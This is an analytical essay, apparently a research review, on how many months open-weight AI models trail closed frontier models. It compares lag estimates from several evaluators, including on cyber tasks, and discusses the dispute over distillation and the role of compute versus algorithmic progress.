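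Leaving out failed attempts can make the typical lag look much shorter than it is. Suppose outsiders try to rebuild ten results, succeed with five after 4, 6, 7, 13 and 23 months, and give up on the rest without reporting it. The median lag is seven months for the successes alone but at least 23 months for all ten attempts.

Companies also don't announce everything they rebuild. DeepMind, for example, kept Gopher to itself for a year. Public records therefore leave out some of the failures of distributed contributors and some of the successes of well-funded labs, which probably makes the contributors look faster than they are and the labs slower.

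The table counts the time from the lab's first announcement to a rebuild that performed about as well on the same measure.

| Lab's result | Rebuild | Time to match | Computing, rebuild against original | What the lab had published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, two students | 6 months | $50,000 against $43,000 | Paper with gaps; smaller models |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, Meta | 23 months | $1.7 million against $12 million | Detailed paper |
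| GPT-3, May 2020 | GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI | Not matched | About a third | Detailed paper |
| AlphaZero (chess), December 2017 | Leela Chess Zero, volunteers | About 13 months | Donated, total unknown | Preliminary paper, then a full one |
| AlphaZero (Go), December 2017 | KataGo, Wu | No direct comparison; passed Facebook's rebuild in 2019 | 1.4 GPU-years against 41 TPU-years | Preliminary paper, then a full one |
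| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | RoseTTAFold, academics | Close after 7 months, not matched | About half | Outline only |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | OpenFold, academics | 19 months | Followed the original recipe | Paper, code and weights |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Chai-1, a start-up | 4 months, on drug-like molecules | About three-quarters | Detailed paper |
| o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight lab | 130 days, on mathematics | Perhaps a tenth | General description only |

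## Measured lags between open-weight and closed models

DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1-preview in 130 days, and several groups now measure this lag for each important open-weight model. The lags compare companies with other companies, since the open-weight model nearly always comes from a lab such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Meta or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). They also show when contestants and fine-tuners outside the companies could start to build on a given level of ability.

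### Lags on general indexes

Most estimates start from an index, a single score that combines a model's results on many tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes the Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, Raschka uses this index to measure the look-back gap, which is how long before the weights' release a closed model first scored as high.

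| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, while the best closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, a level Anthropic had reached on 9 June. Amazon is far richer than Moonshot, so wealth alone doesn't determine how closely a company follows the leaders.

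*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied a similar rule to another Artificial Analysis score, the Intelligence Index, and found that 23 of 324 open models had beaten every earlier open model. Their lags ranged from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The older figures are less reliable because the index consists of tests that are hard for today's models, so models from 2023 all score near the bottom, where small differences mean little.

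On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of four months in early 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

Epoch AI's method tends to give shorter lags than Raschka's. In Epoch's data, Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scores 149.9 on the index, practically the same as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier and scores 150.0. But Epoch AI counts from when the frontier moved past a score, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, didn't come out until 18 November 2025. By that rule, GLM-5.1 was less than five months behind.

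Mozilla measured the lag by the length of the tasks that models can finish. For each model, METR estimates how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models could.

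The lag of Chinese models behind American ones differs from the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, though headlines often conflate the two. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. That is longer than Epoch's estimate of the open-weight lag, partly because Meta, an American company, published some of the best open models of 2023 and 2024. The two measures have been much closer since Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024.

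### How CAISI scores a model

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) tested the model in April and found it level with GPT-5, then about eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old.

CAISI's scoring method comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who have answered different questions. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

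p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability.

The formula is easier to interpret in odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are *e*^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, the difficulty cancels, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI scales ability so that a 400-point difference means a tenfold difference in odds and a 200-point difference means about a threefold one.

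GPT-5.5, the leading American model at the time, scored 1260, and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). The table shows the corresponding success rates.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 99% | 88% |
| Easy for GPT-5.5 | 90% | 39% |
| Even chance for GPT-5.5 | 50% | 7% |

None of CAISI's benchmarks shows a fourteenfold difference in the overall odds of success. The largest difference is about fivefold, on a set of hacking challenges that GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the time and V4 Pro 32%. The formula predicts a smaller overall difference when a benchmark's tasks vary a lot in difficulty. For example, if GPT-5.5 solved a third of the tasks 99% of the time, a third 50% of the time and a third 1% of the time, it would score 50% overall and V4 Pro about 31%, a twofold difference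 in odds. The difference shrinks because both models solve most of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones.

CAISI estimates the lag in months by finding an older closed model with a similar score. If GPT-5 scored about 800, American models gained roughly 54 points a month between August 2025 and April 2026. V4 Pro's score has a margin of error of 28 points either way, or about two weeks of progress at that pace, so sampling noise can't explain the difference between a two-month lag and an eight-month lag.

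CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a shorter lag for that model, which came out in June. Overall, it matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and on cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Claude Opus 4.8.

### Objections to CAISI's method

According to Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (2026), most of the gap comes from three of the nine benchmarks on which CAISI tested V4 Pro. One is the set of hacking challenges, where CAISI ran only part of the test on V4 Pro and estimated the rest with its statistical model. Another is PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in a different language. The third is ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI scored differently from the official leaderboard.

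The weighting supports their point. CAISI weights five subject areas equally and splits each area's weight equally among its benchmarks. The hacking challenges and ARC-AGI-2 were each the only test in their area, so each counted for a fifth of the total. PortBench counted for a tenth, so these three tests made up half the weight in V4 Pro's results.

The other tests, however, left less room for a gap. On the three mathematics benchmarks, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro all scored between 92% and 100%. CAISI also says it chose its benchmarks before it had the results. It ran V4 Pro on hardware it rented and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that the model was working properly.

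Brand and Lambert also object to the software CAISI uses to run the models. CAISI gives each model a simple loop, a command line and a fixed limit on text, whereas programmers use products such as Claude Code, which developers train their models to work with. Brand and Lambert note that in simple setups, porting a large program to another language looks impossible for models, although Bun, a widely used programming tool, has already been ported with a million lines of changes.

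Better software would raise the scores of closed models too, so it may not shrink the gap. Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones in real use than Lambert does.

CAISI's July assessment does not address these objections. It omits ARC-AGI-2 and adds ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write attacks on software. It runs ExploitBench with a setup close to the official one but keeps the simple loop for the other agent tests. It also keeps PortBench, on which GLM-5.2 scored 42%, about the same as V4 Pro's 44%, and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

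### Lags on cyber tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag only on hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

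The other test is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and wasn't at the frontier on cyber tasks even then. V4 Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than AISI's headline range.

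AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model can also stall on a network because it can't follow a long plan, even if it has the technical skill for the next step. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its results probably understate their ability slightly.

Open models were cheaper in these tests. At list prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although repeated attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

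Barry reports a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, on Epoch AI's cyber index. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build a working attack from a known flaw. AISI's short tasks cover a wider range of skills, which may partly explain why the two estimates differ.

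### Why one model has several lags

The estimates for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 run from about two months to eight.

| Source | Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own choice of benchmarks | About 2 months | About 2 months (coding) |
| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |
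| CAISI | Tests in several subjects | 8 months | 6 months |

Much of the difference comes from whether developers could see the tests. V4 Pro was five points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and 16 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private.

*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, shows the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models trail closed ones by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six months on public ones. On each benchmark, the team measured how long open models took to catch up at separate score thresholds, about five percentage points apart.

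Some errors could make the lags measured on private benchmarks too long. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, one of these benchmarks, and closed models have seen ARC puzzles during testing, so some closed scores may be too high. Private testers also often rent open models from outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform worse than the originals. However, the WeirdML team suspects that developers tune their models toward the kinds of task that make good benchmarks, so the lag on real work may be even longer.

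This method also gives longer lags than Raschka's rule because it counts every threshold that a new open model passes. Raschka's rule counts only the model's highest score, which closed models reached most recently, so it always gives the shortest gap that the release closes. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 337 came 64 days after Anthropic first reached that score. Its weights came out 148 days after Anthropic reached 323, the level of Claude Fable 5. If no other open model had reached 323 before then, the release closed gaps of both 64 and 148 days, and Raschka's rule would record only the 64-day gap.

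Counting from a closed model's public release, as Raschka does, also leaves out the time the lab had the model before releasing it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, and launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use two months later. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, point out that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the launch of Fable 5. Adding 114 days to a measured lag of three or four months would roughly double it.

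CAISI tested the closed models with some safeguards switched off. This measures what the companies have built, but members of the public who ask the same models to write an attack may get a refusal.

A single number can hide large differences between skills. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 ranked first in a public ranking for building websites and was half a point behind GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of command-line work. On a test of professional office work, it was 92 rating points behind Fable 5, which implies that Fable 5 would win about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. Companies ran most of these tests themselves. CAISI's formula can also hide these differences, because it gives each model a single ability score and assumes that the same tasks are hard for all models.

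### Whether the lag is shrinking

In June, Dborin forecast that the lag between open-weight and closed models on the Intelligence Index would reach zero around 3 December 2026. The forecast extended a straight line through the lag, which had shrunk since the summer of 2024. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date, using the Progress Index.

Dborin did not believe the forecast, so he repeated the calculation on all 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had measured. The average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag on coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others had grown moderately. An index that weights coding heavily would therefore show open models catching up, even if they were falling further behind elsewhere.

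A straight line is also a poor model of how a lag changes over time. Copying helps a company catch up but not overtake, so the last few months should be harder to remove than the first few. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a forum post from the same summer, replotted the lags using Epoch AI's index and didn't find the sharp fall at the end.

Extrapolating Mozilla's trends gives a similar result. Task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla describes a gap that resets with each release cycle and doesn't predict that open models will catch up.

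Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest case that open models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and use benchmarks typical of each to measure how long open models took to match the first strong closed one. They conclude that this lag has halved with each era. For reasoning models, the lag was 8.5 months, from o1-preview to an updated version of R1 in May 2025. For models that work as agents, it was 4.8 months measured from Opus 4.5 and six months measured from GPT-5.2.

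The fall from 8.5 months to six is 29%, and the fall to 4.8 months is 44%, so "halved" overstates the change for the latest era. The trend also rests on three eras, and Cloutier and colleagues had to choose a starting model for each. They count the original R1 as 12.1 points behind o1 on their tests, whereas Raschka counts it as level with o1-preview after 130 days. Using Raschka's date, the gap in the reasoning era took 4.3 months to close, and the lag would not have fallen at all in the agent era.

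Other estimates show the lag growing. The WeirdML team found that it was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four. AISI's estimate of the cyber lag shrank, though its most recent range overlaps the earlier one. Together, the estimates support a lag of several months that has fallen in coding and probably in hacking, with no clear trend in general ability.

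### Testing a lag as a forecast

Claude Mythos Preview is a test of whether past lags predict future ones. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up over earlier models. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence found a major advance in turning software flaws into working attacks. If AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months held, an open model would match Mythos Preview on cyber tasks between early August and early November. AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat such a large jump.

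Kimi K3 came too early and was too weak to show how long open-weight models take to match Mythos Preview. Moonshot was due to release its weights by 27 July, less than four months after Mythos Preview. AISI and CAISI tested the model together before then, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the most capable American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
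|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed all 32 steps | Not given | 1 in 10 | Up to 7 in 10 |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full control of the target program | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

The two institutes called the results preliminary and ran only some of their usual tests. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The lag in general ability was therefore a poor guide to hacking ability in this case.

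GLM-5.3 came closer to the closed models in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai at first gave the model only to selected security partners. By Z.ai's own figures, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It did much worse at exploiting flaws, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-writing tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

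Neither those scores nor Barry's estimate shows whether GLM-5.3 equalled the earlier Mythos Preview. Counting back six to seven months from Epoch AI's publication in mid-October gives a date between mid-March and mid-April, a period that includes the announcement of Mythos Preview. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement gives January or February, when no closed model had made the jump.

The clearest match came with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In December AISI tested it on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than The Last Ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach that level. Moonshot had published the weights on 4 November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and 211 days after it announced Mythos Preview. The seven-month forecast window, counted from that announcement, ended on 7 November,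 three days after the weights came out.

AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Anthropic's Mythos 5 rather than the earlier Mythos Preview, so the forecast succeeded only if Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which seems likely. The comparison covers attacks on networks, and neither model completed AISI's hardest one. It doesn't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro can write attacks on software as well as Mythos Preview, the skill in which Epoch AI found the jump.

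A forecast based on the four-month lag in Epoch AI's general index would have put an open-weight equal in early August, about three months too soon. One based on CAISI's eight-month lag for V4 Pro would have put it in December, a month too late. AISI's range was more accurate, partly because AISI had measured the same kind of skill and partly because a three-month window is easier to get right than a single date.

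## What outsiders take from the labs, and what limited compute denies them

Moonshot matched a closed model's score 64 days after its release, and contestants using open-weight models have come close to the labs on puzzles and school mathematics. But outsiders have rarely been first to reach a new general ability. They can move quickly because the labs have already done the most expensive work and published, sold or lost control of many of the results.

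### What the labs supply

The most valuable thing an outsider can get from the labs is a trained model. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 for free, while Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. An H100 chip running at 30% of its peak speed does about 3 × 10^14 operations a second, so at $2.50 per chip per hour the computation would cost about $9 million.

Published methods save outsiders time as well as money. In the NanoGPT speedrun, ideas taken directly from papers and software libraries produced more than half of the gain. Outsiders also contribute methods of their own, such as Muon, but closed labs can read everything outsiders publish without having to publish their own work.

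Companies also lend or donate compute, as Google did for Leahy's GPT-2 rebuild. OpenAI offered $1 million in compute credits for Parameter Golf, which was a lot for a contest, but at the price above it would buy only about a tenth of the computation behind R1.

People who change jobs take knowledge out of the labs, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI. Higher pay tends to draw people toward the labs. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek.

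### How distillation works, and how much it saves

Outsiders can also train their own models on the answers of a lab's model, as hobbyists did with ChatGPT's in 2023. Most people now call this "distillation" too, but in the strict sense of the word, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "Paris" 90% and "Lyon" 6%, the student learns both numbers, while a customer of a closed model usually sees only the word "Paris".

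DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, using about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token. The table gives scores on AIME, the olympiad qualifying exam; MATH, which has easier competition problems; and GPQA, which has hard science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
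|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student kept 95% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 70% on AIME. On GPQA, where each question has four options, the smallest student scored only nine points above the 25% expected from guessing. Distillation would seem to make a large model nearly redundant if MATH were the only test.

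Distillation took several times less compute than training an ordinary model to the same score on GPQA, and more than a hundred times less on MATH. Epoch AI thinks savings across many skills are more informative, but it has less evidence for them. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to its mini version only 56% of the time. From such cases Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce compute several-fold but probably not tenfold.

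Distillation also has limits that more data won't remove. Student models tend to know fewer facts than their teachers, and a lab can withhold its best model. Learning to reason across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, so a follower still has to build and pay to run that system.

### The dispute over distillation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. The last column assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from Lambert.

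| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent work, coding, vision | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | 130 billion |

MiniMax's total is almost 90 times DeepSeek's, so the accusation supports different conclusions about each company. MiniMax's total is about 30 times what DeepSeek used to teach its Qwen students, and Lambert thinks data on that scale could meaningfully improve a model. DeepSeek's total is less than half of what it used for those students. It may still have mattered, because DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and grades can guide reinforcement learning without much text.

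Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and request data, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also says that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The announcement describes this evidence but doesn't include the logs, so outsiders can't check the claims. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, and it used the findings to argue for keeping chip controls. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

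In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, formerly of the AI company SenseTime, calling the complaint an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian is right that distillation is common across the industry, and Anthropic says so too. But Anthropic objects to fraudulent accounts and to rivals copying a model without its owner's permission.

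People disagreed about whether Kimi K3 involved distillation at all. The White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for this and pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

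The dates limit what Moonshot could have copied from Fable 5, which came out on 9 June. Kimi K3 was in a public ranking by 17 July, 38 days later. That is too little time to train a large model from scratch but enough to fine-tune one on Fable 5's answers. K3 also did far worse than the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. Distillation can pass on only what appears in a model's answers, and closed labs try to block requests for attack code.

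In September, Anthropic made a different kind of allegation, that Chinese labs had passed customers' prompts to Claude and presented its answers as their own (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, 2026). If that happened while a model was being tested through its developer's own service, the score would partly reflect Claude's performance. Testers can rule this out by running the downloaded weights themselves, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

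None of these public claims shows how much distillation shortens the open-weight lag. Some models follow a leading release quickly without being distilled from it. Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Claude Opus 4.6, and Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* notes that nobody has suggested GLM-5 drew on Opus. In the same article, Shayne Longpre of MIT calls copying by distillation "an unavoidable problem".

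### The argument from a tenfold compute gap

Epoch AI asked in April 2026 whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or distilling their models. Any of these narrows the gap only if it helps the labs with less compute more than it helps the leaders. If both become twice as efficient, the gap stays tenfold. Epoch AI concluded that the labs with less compute probably couldn't close the gap, but acknowledged that its evidence was limited.

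Scarce compute pushes researchers to invent ways to economise. DeepSeek devised a way to cut the memory a model needs for long texts, as well as the training algorithm behind R1. A lab with small training runs also loses less when a risky idea fails. But AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so richer labs can test more ideas. They can also hire more of the best researchers. Between them, Google and OpenAI produced the Transformer, modern language models and reasoning models.

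### Whether new algorithms need large experiments

Experiments on past algorithmic improvements suggest another way that compute matters. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given quality 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested well-known improvements on small models and could account for a reduction of less than 100-fold, even after adding other studies' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested.

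They then trained older and newer designs at several sizes. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Its advantage grows because its error falls faster as compute increases. If the old design's error is proportional to *C*^−0.08, where *C* is the compute, and the new design's to *C*^−0.10, the old design needs *C*^1.25 to match the new one. The new design's advantage therefore grows as *C*^0.25, which makes it ten times larger with 10,000 times more compute.

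| Change | Estimated gain at 2023's training scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to early Transformers | 352x |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7x |
| Other changes combined | 2.6x |

The total is about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the two changes whose value grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained much more from new algorithms than those with small budgets.

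A record speedrun in March 2026 took 86 seconds on eight H100s, or at most about 7 × 10^17 operations. Training R1 took roughly six million times as many. A method that helps only in large runs would look useless in the speedrun, and contestants would sensibly drop it. Small experiments have misled labs too. OpenAI's early rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text was wrong partly because its test models were small.

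The 352-fold figure is less certain than the measured gains. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with at most 29 million parameters and extended the trend to far larger runs, where a small error in the slope greatly changes the estimate. They also left out reinforcement learning and did not test training data. *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper, suggests a different interpretation of their result, that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were building larger and larger models. Researchers who expected to keep working at small scale might have found other methods.

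Davidson, of the research group Forethought, thinks the scale-dependence of algorithms matters little for a lab that compares this year's methods with last year's. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a 3.3-fold yearly gain shrinks to 2.5-fold when the lab doesn't increase its compute. This is reassuring for an open-weight lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute, but much less so for a hobbyist with a millionth.

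Better data may help small developers more than better training recipes do. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using up to 10^19 operations each, with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The results are noisy because they rest on fairly easy benchmarks, but they suggest that the speedrun excludes the most productive kind of improvement, since its rules fix the training text.

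Making a discovery can take much less computation than using it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the computation needed to develop 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2. Nine needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, though some still needed many chips to test.

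| Innovation | Operations used in the original research |
|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 |
| The Transformer | 4 × 10^19 |
| RMSNorm, a way to keep training stable | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| FlashAttention, which makes Transformers faster | 6 × 10^20 |

Google researchers ran the published Transformer experiments on a single machine with eight chips. At the prices used earlier, those experiments would cost less than $100 today, which weakens Epoch AI's point that the great inventions came from rich labs.

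Barnett counts only the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea, leaving out failed attempts, earlier work and later tests at scale, so the total compute used was higher. Barnett also weights every innovation equally, while Gundlach and colleagues find that a few account for most of the gain. The Transformer was extremely valuable and took little compute to invent, but the proof of its value came from much larger models. Similarly, hobbyists invented Muon, and Moonshot ran the large tests.

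Discoveries that need little compute may also be getting rarer. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, Barnett found that the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, the median would reach 10^24 operations, a quarter of what R1 took.

### Copying and distilling across the gap

Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold difference. One economic study found that when other companies with similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rises by only 2–3%. Rich labs can also copy poor ones. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more compute on experiments than on final runs, which they wouldn't need to do if copying were enough.

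The best counterexample is reasoning models, where DeepSeek matched o1 on mathematics with perhaps a tenth of the training compute. Copying can also favor followers more than Epoch AI's account suggests, because leaders learn little from methods they already know. But leaders are publishing less, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that secret methods and private data could slow developers with little compute. It argues that these developers would keep catching up to any fixed level of ability as long as some progress is shared.

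The measured lags allow a rough check of the argument. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1-fold a year in the compute behind notable models, and Barnett cites a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability. If everyone gets the better algorithms at once, the leaders' effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, and a lab with a tenth of their compute should be 11 months behind. Many estimates put open-weight labs four to seven months behind, which implies an effective compute gap of about 2.3-fold to 4.3-fold. Something has therefore narrowed the tenfold gap by a factor of between two and four.

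That agrees with Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving from distillation, but there could be other explanations. Open-weight labs may tune harder for public tests, or the gap in training compute may be smaller than the gap in total spending. The calculation also assumes that algorithms are worth the same at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute. The result supports Epoch AI's conclusion that followers can narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

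### Smaller training runs, large research budgets

In December 2026, Anthropic published figures that seem to make compute less important. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

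A run of 10^26 operations would still cost about $230 million at the prices used above. The statement also applies to most models rather than all. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he explains that labs still spend it on experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. If research and development takes 80% of the compute behind a model, as in the estimates Lambert cites, a final run of 10^26 operations comes with another 4 × 10^26 that isn't counted in its training compute. Outsiders who saw only the final run would badly underestimate the compute needed to learn how to do it.

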